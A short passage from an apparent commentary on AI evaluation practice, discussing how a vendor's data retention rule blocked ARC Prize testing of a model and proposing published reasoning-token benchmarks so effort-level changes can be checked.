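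Data retention rules can prevent a test. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize, which insists that vendors retain nothing from its unpublished games, declined to run its verified tests on the model. An exemption for recognized testers would solve this, although Anthropic might object that it keeps the data to detect misuse.

Vendors could also make effort labels checkable by publishing a fixed set of a few hundred questions and the typical number of reasoning tokens each model uses on them at each level. They could update the figures whenever they change a setting. With such figures for ChatGPT's thinking levels, OpenAI might have caught its accidental cut to Extended in January 2026 within a day instead of 25.
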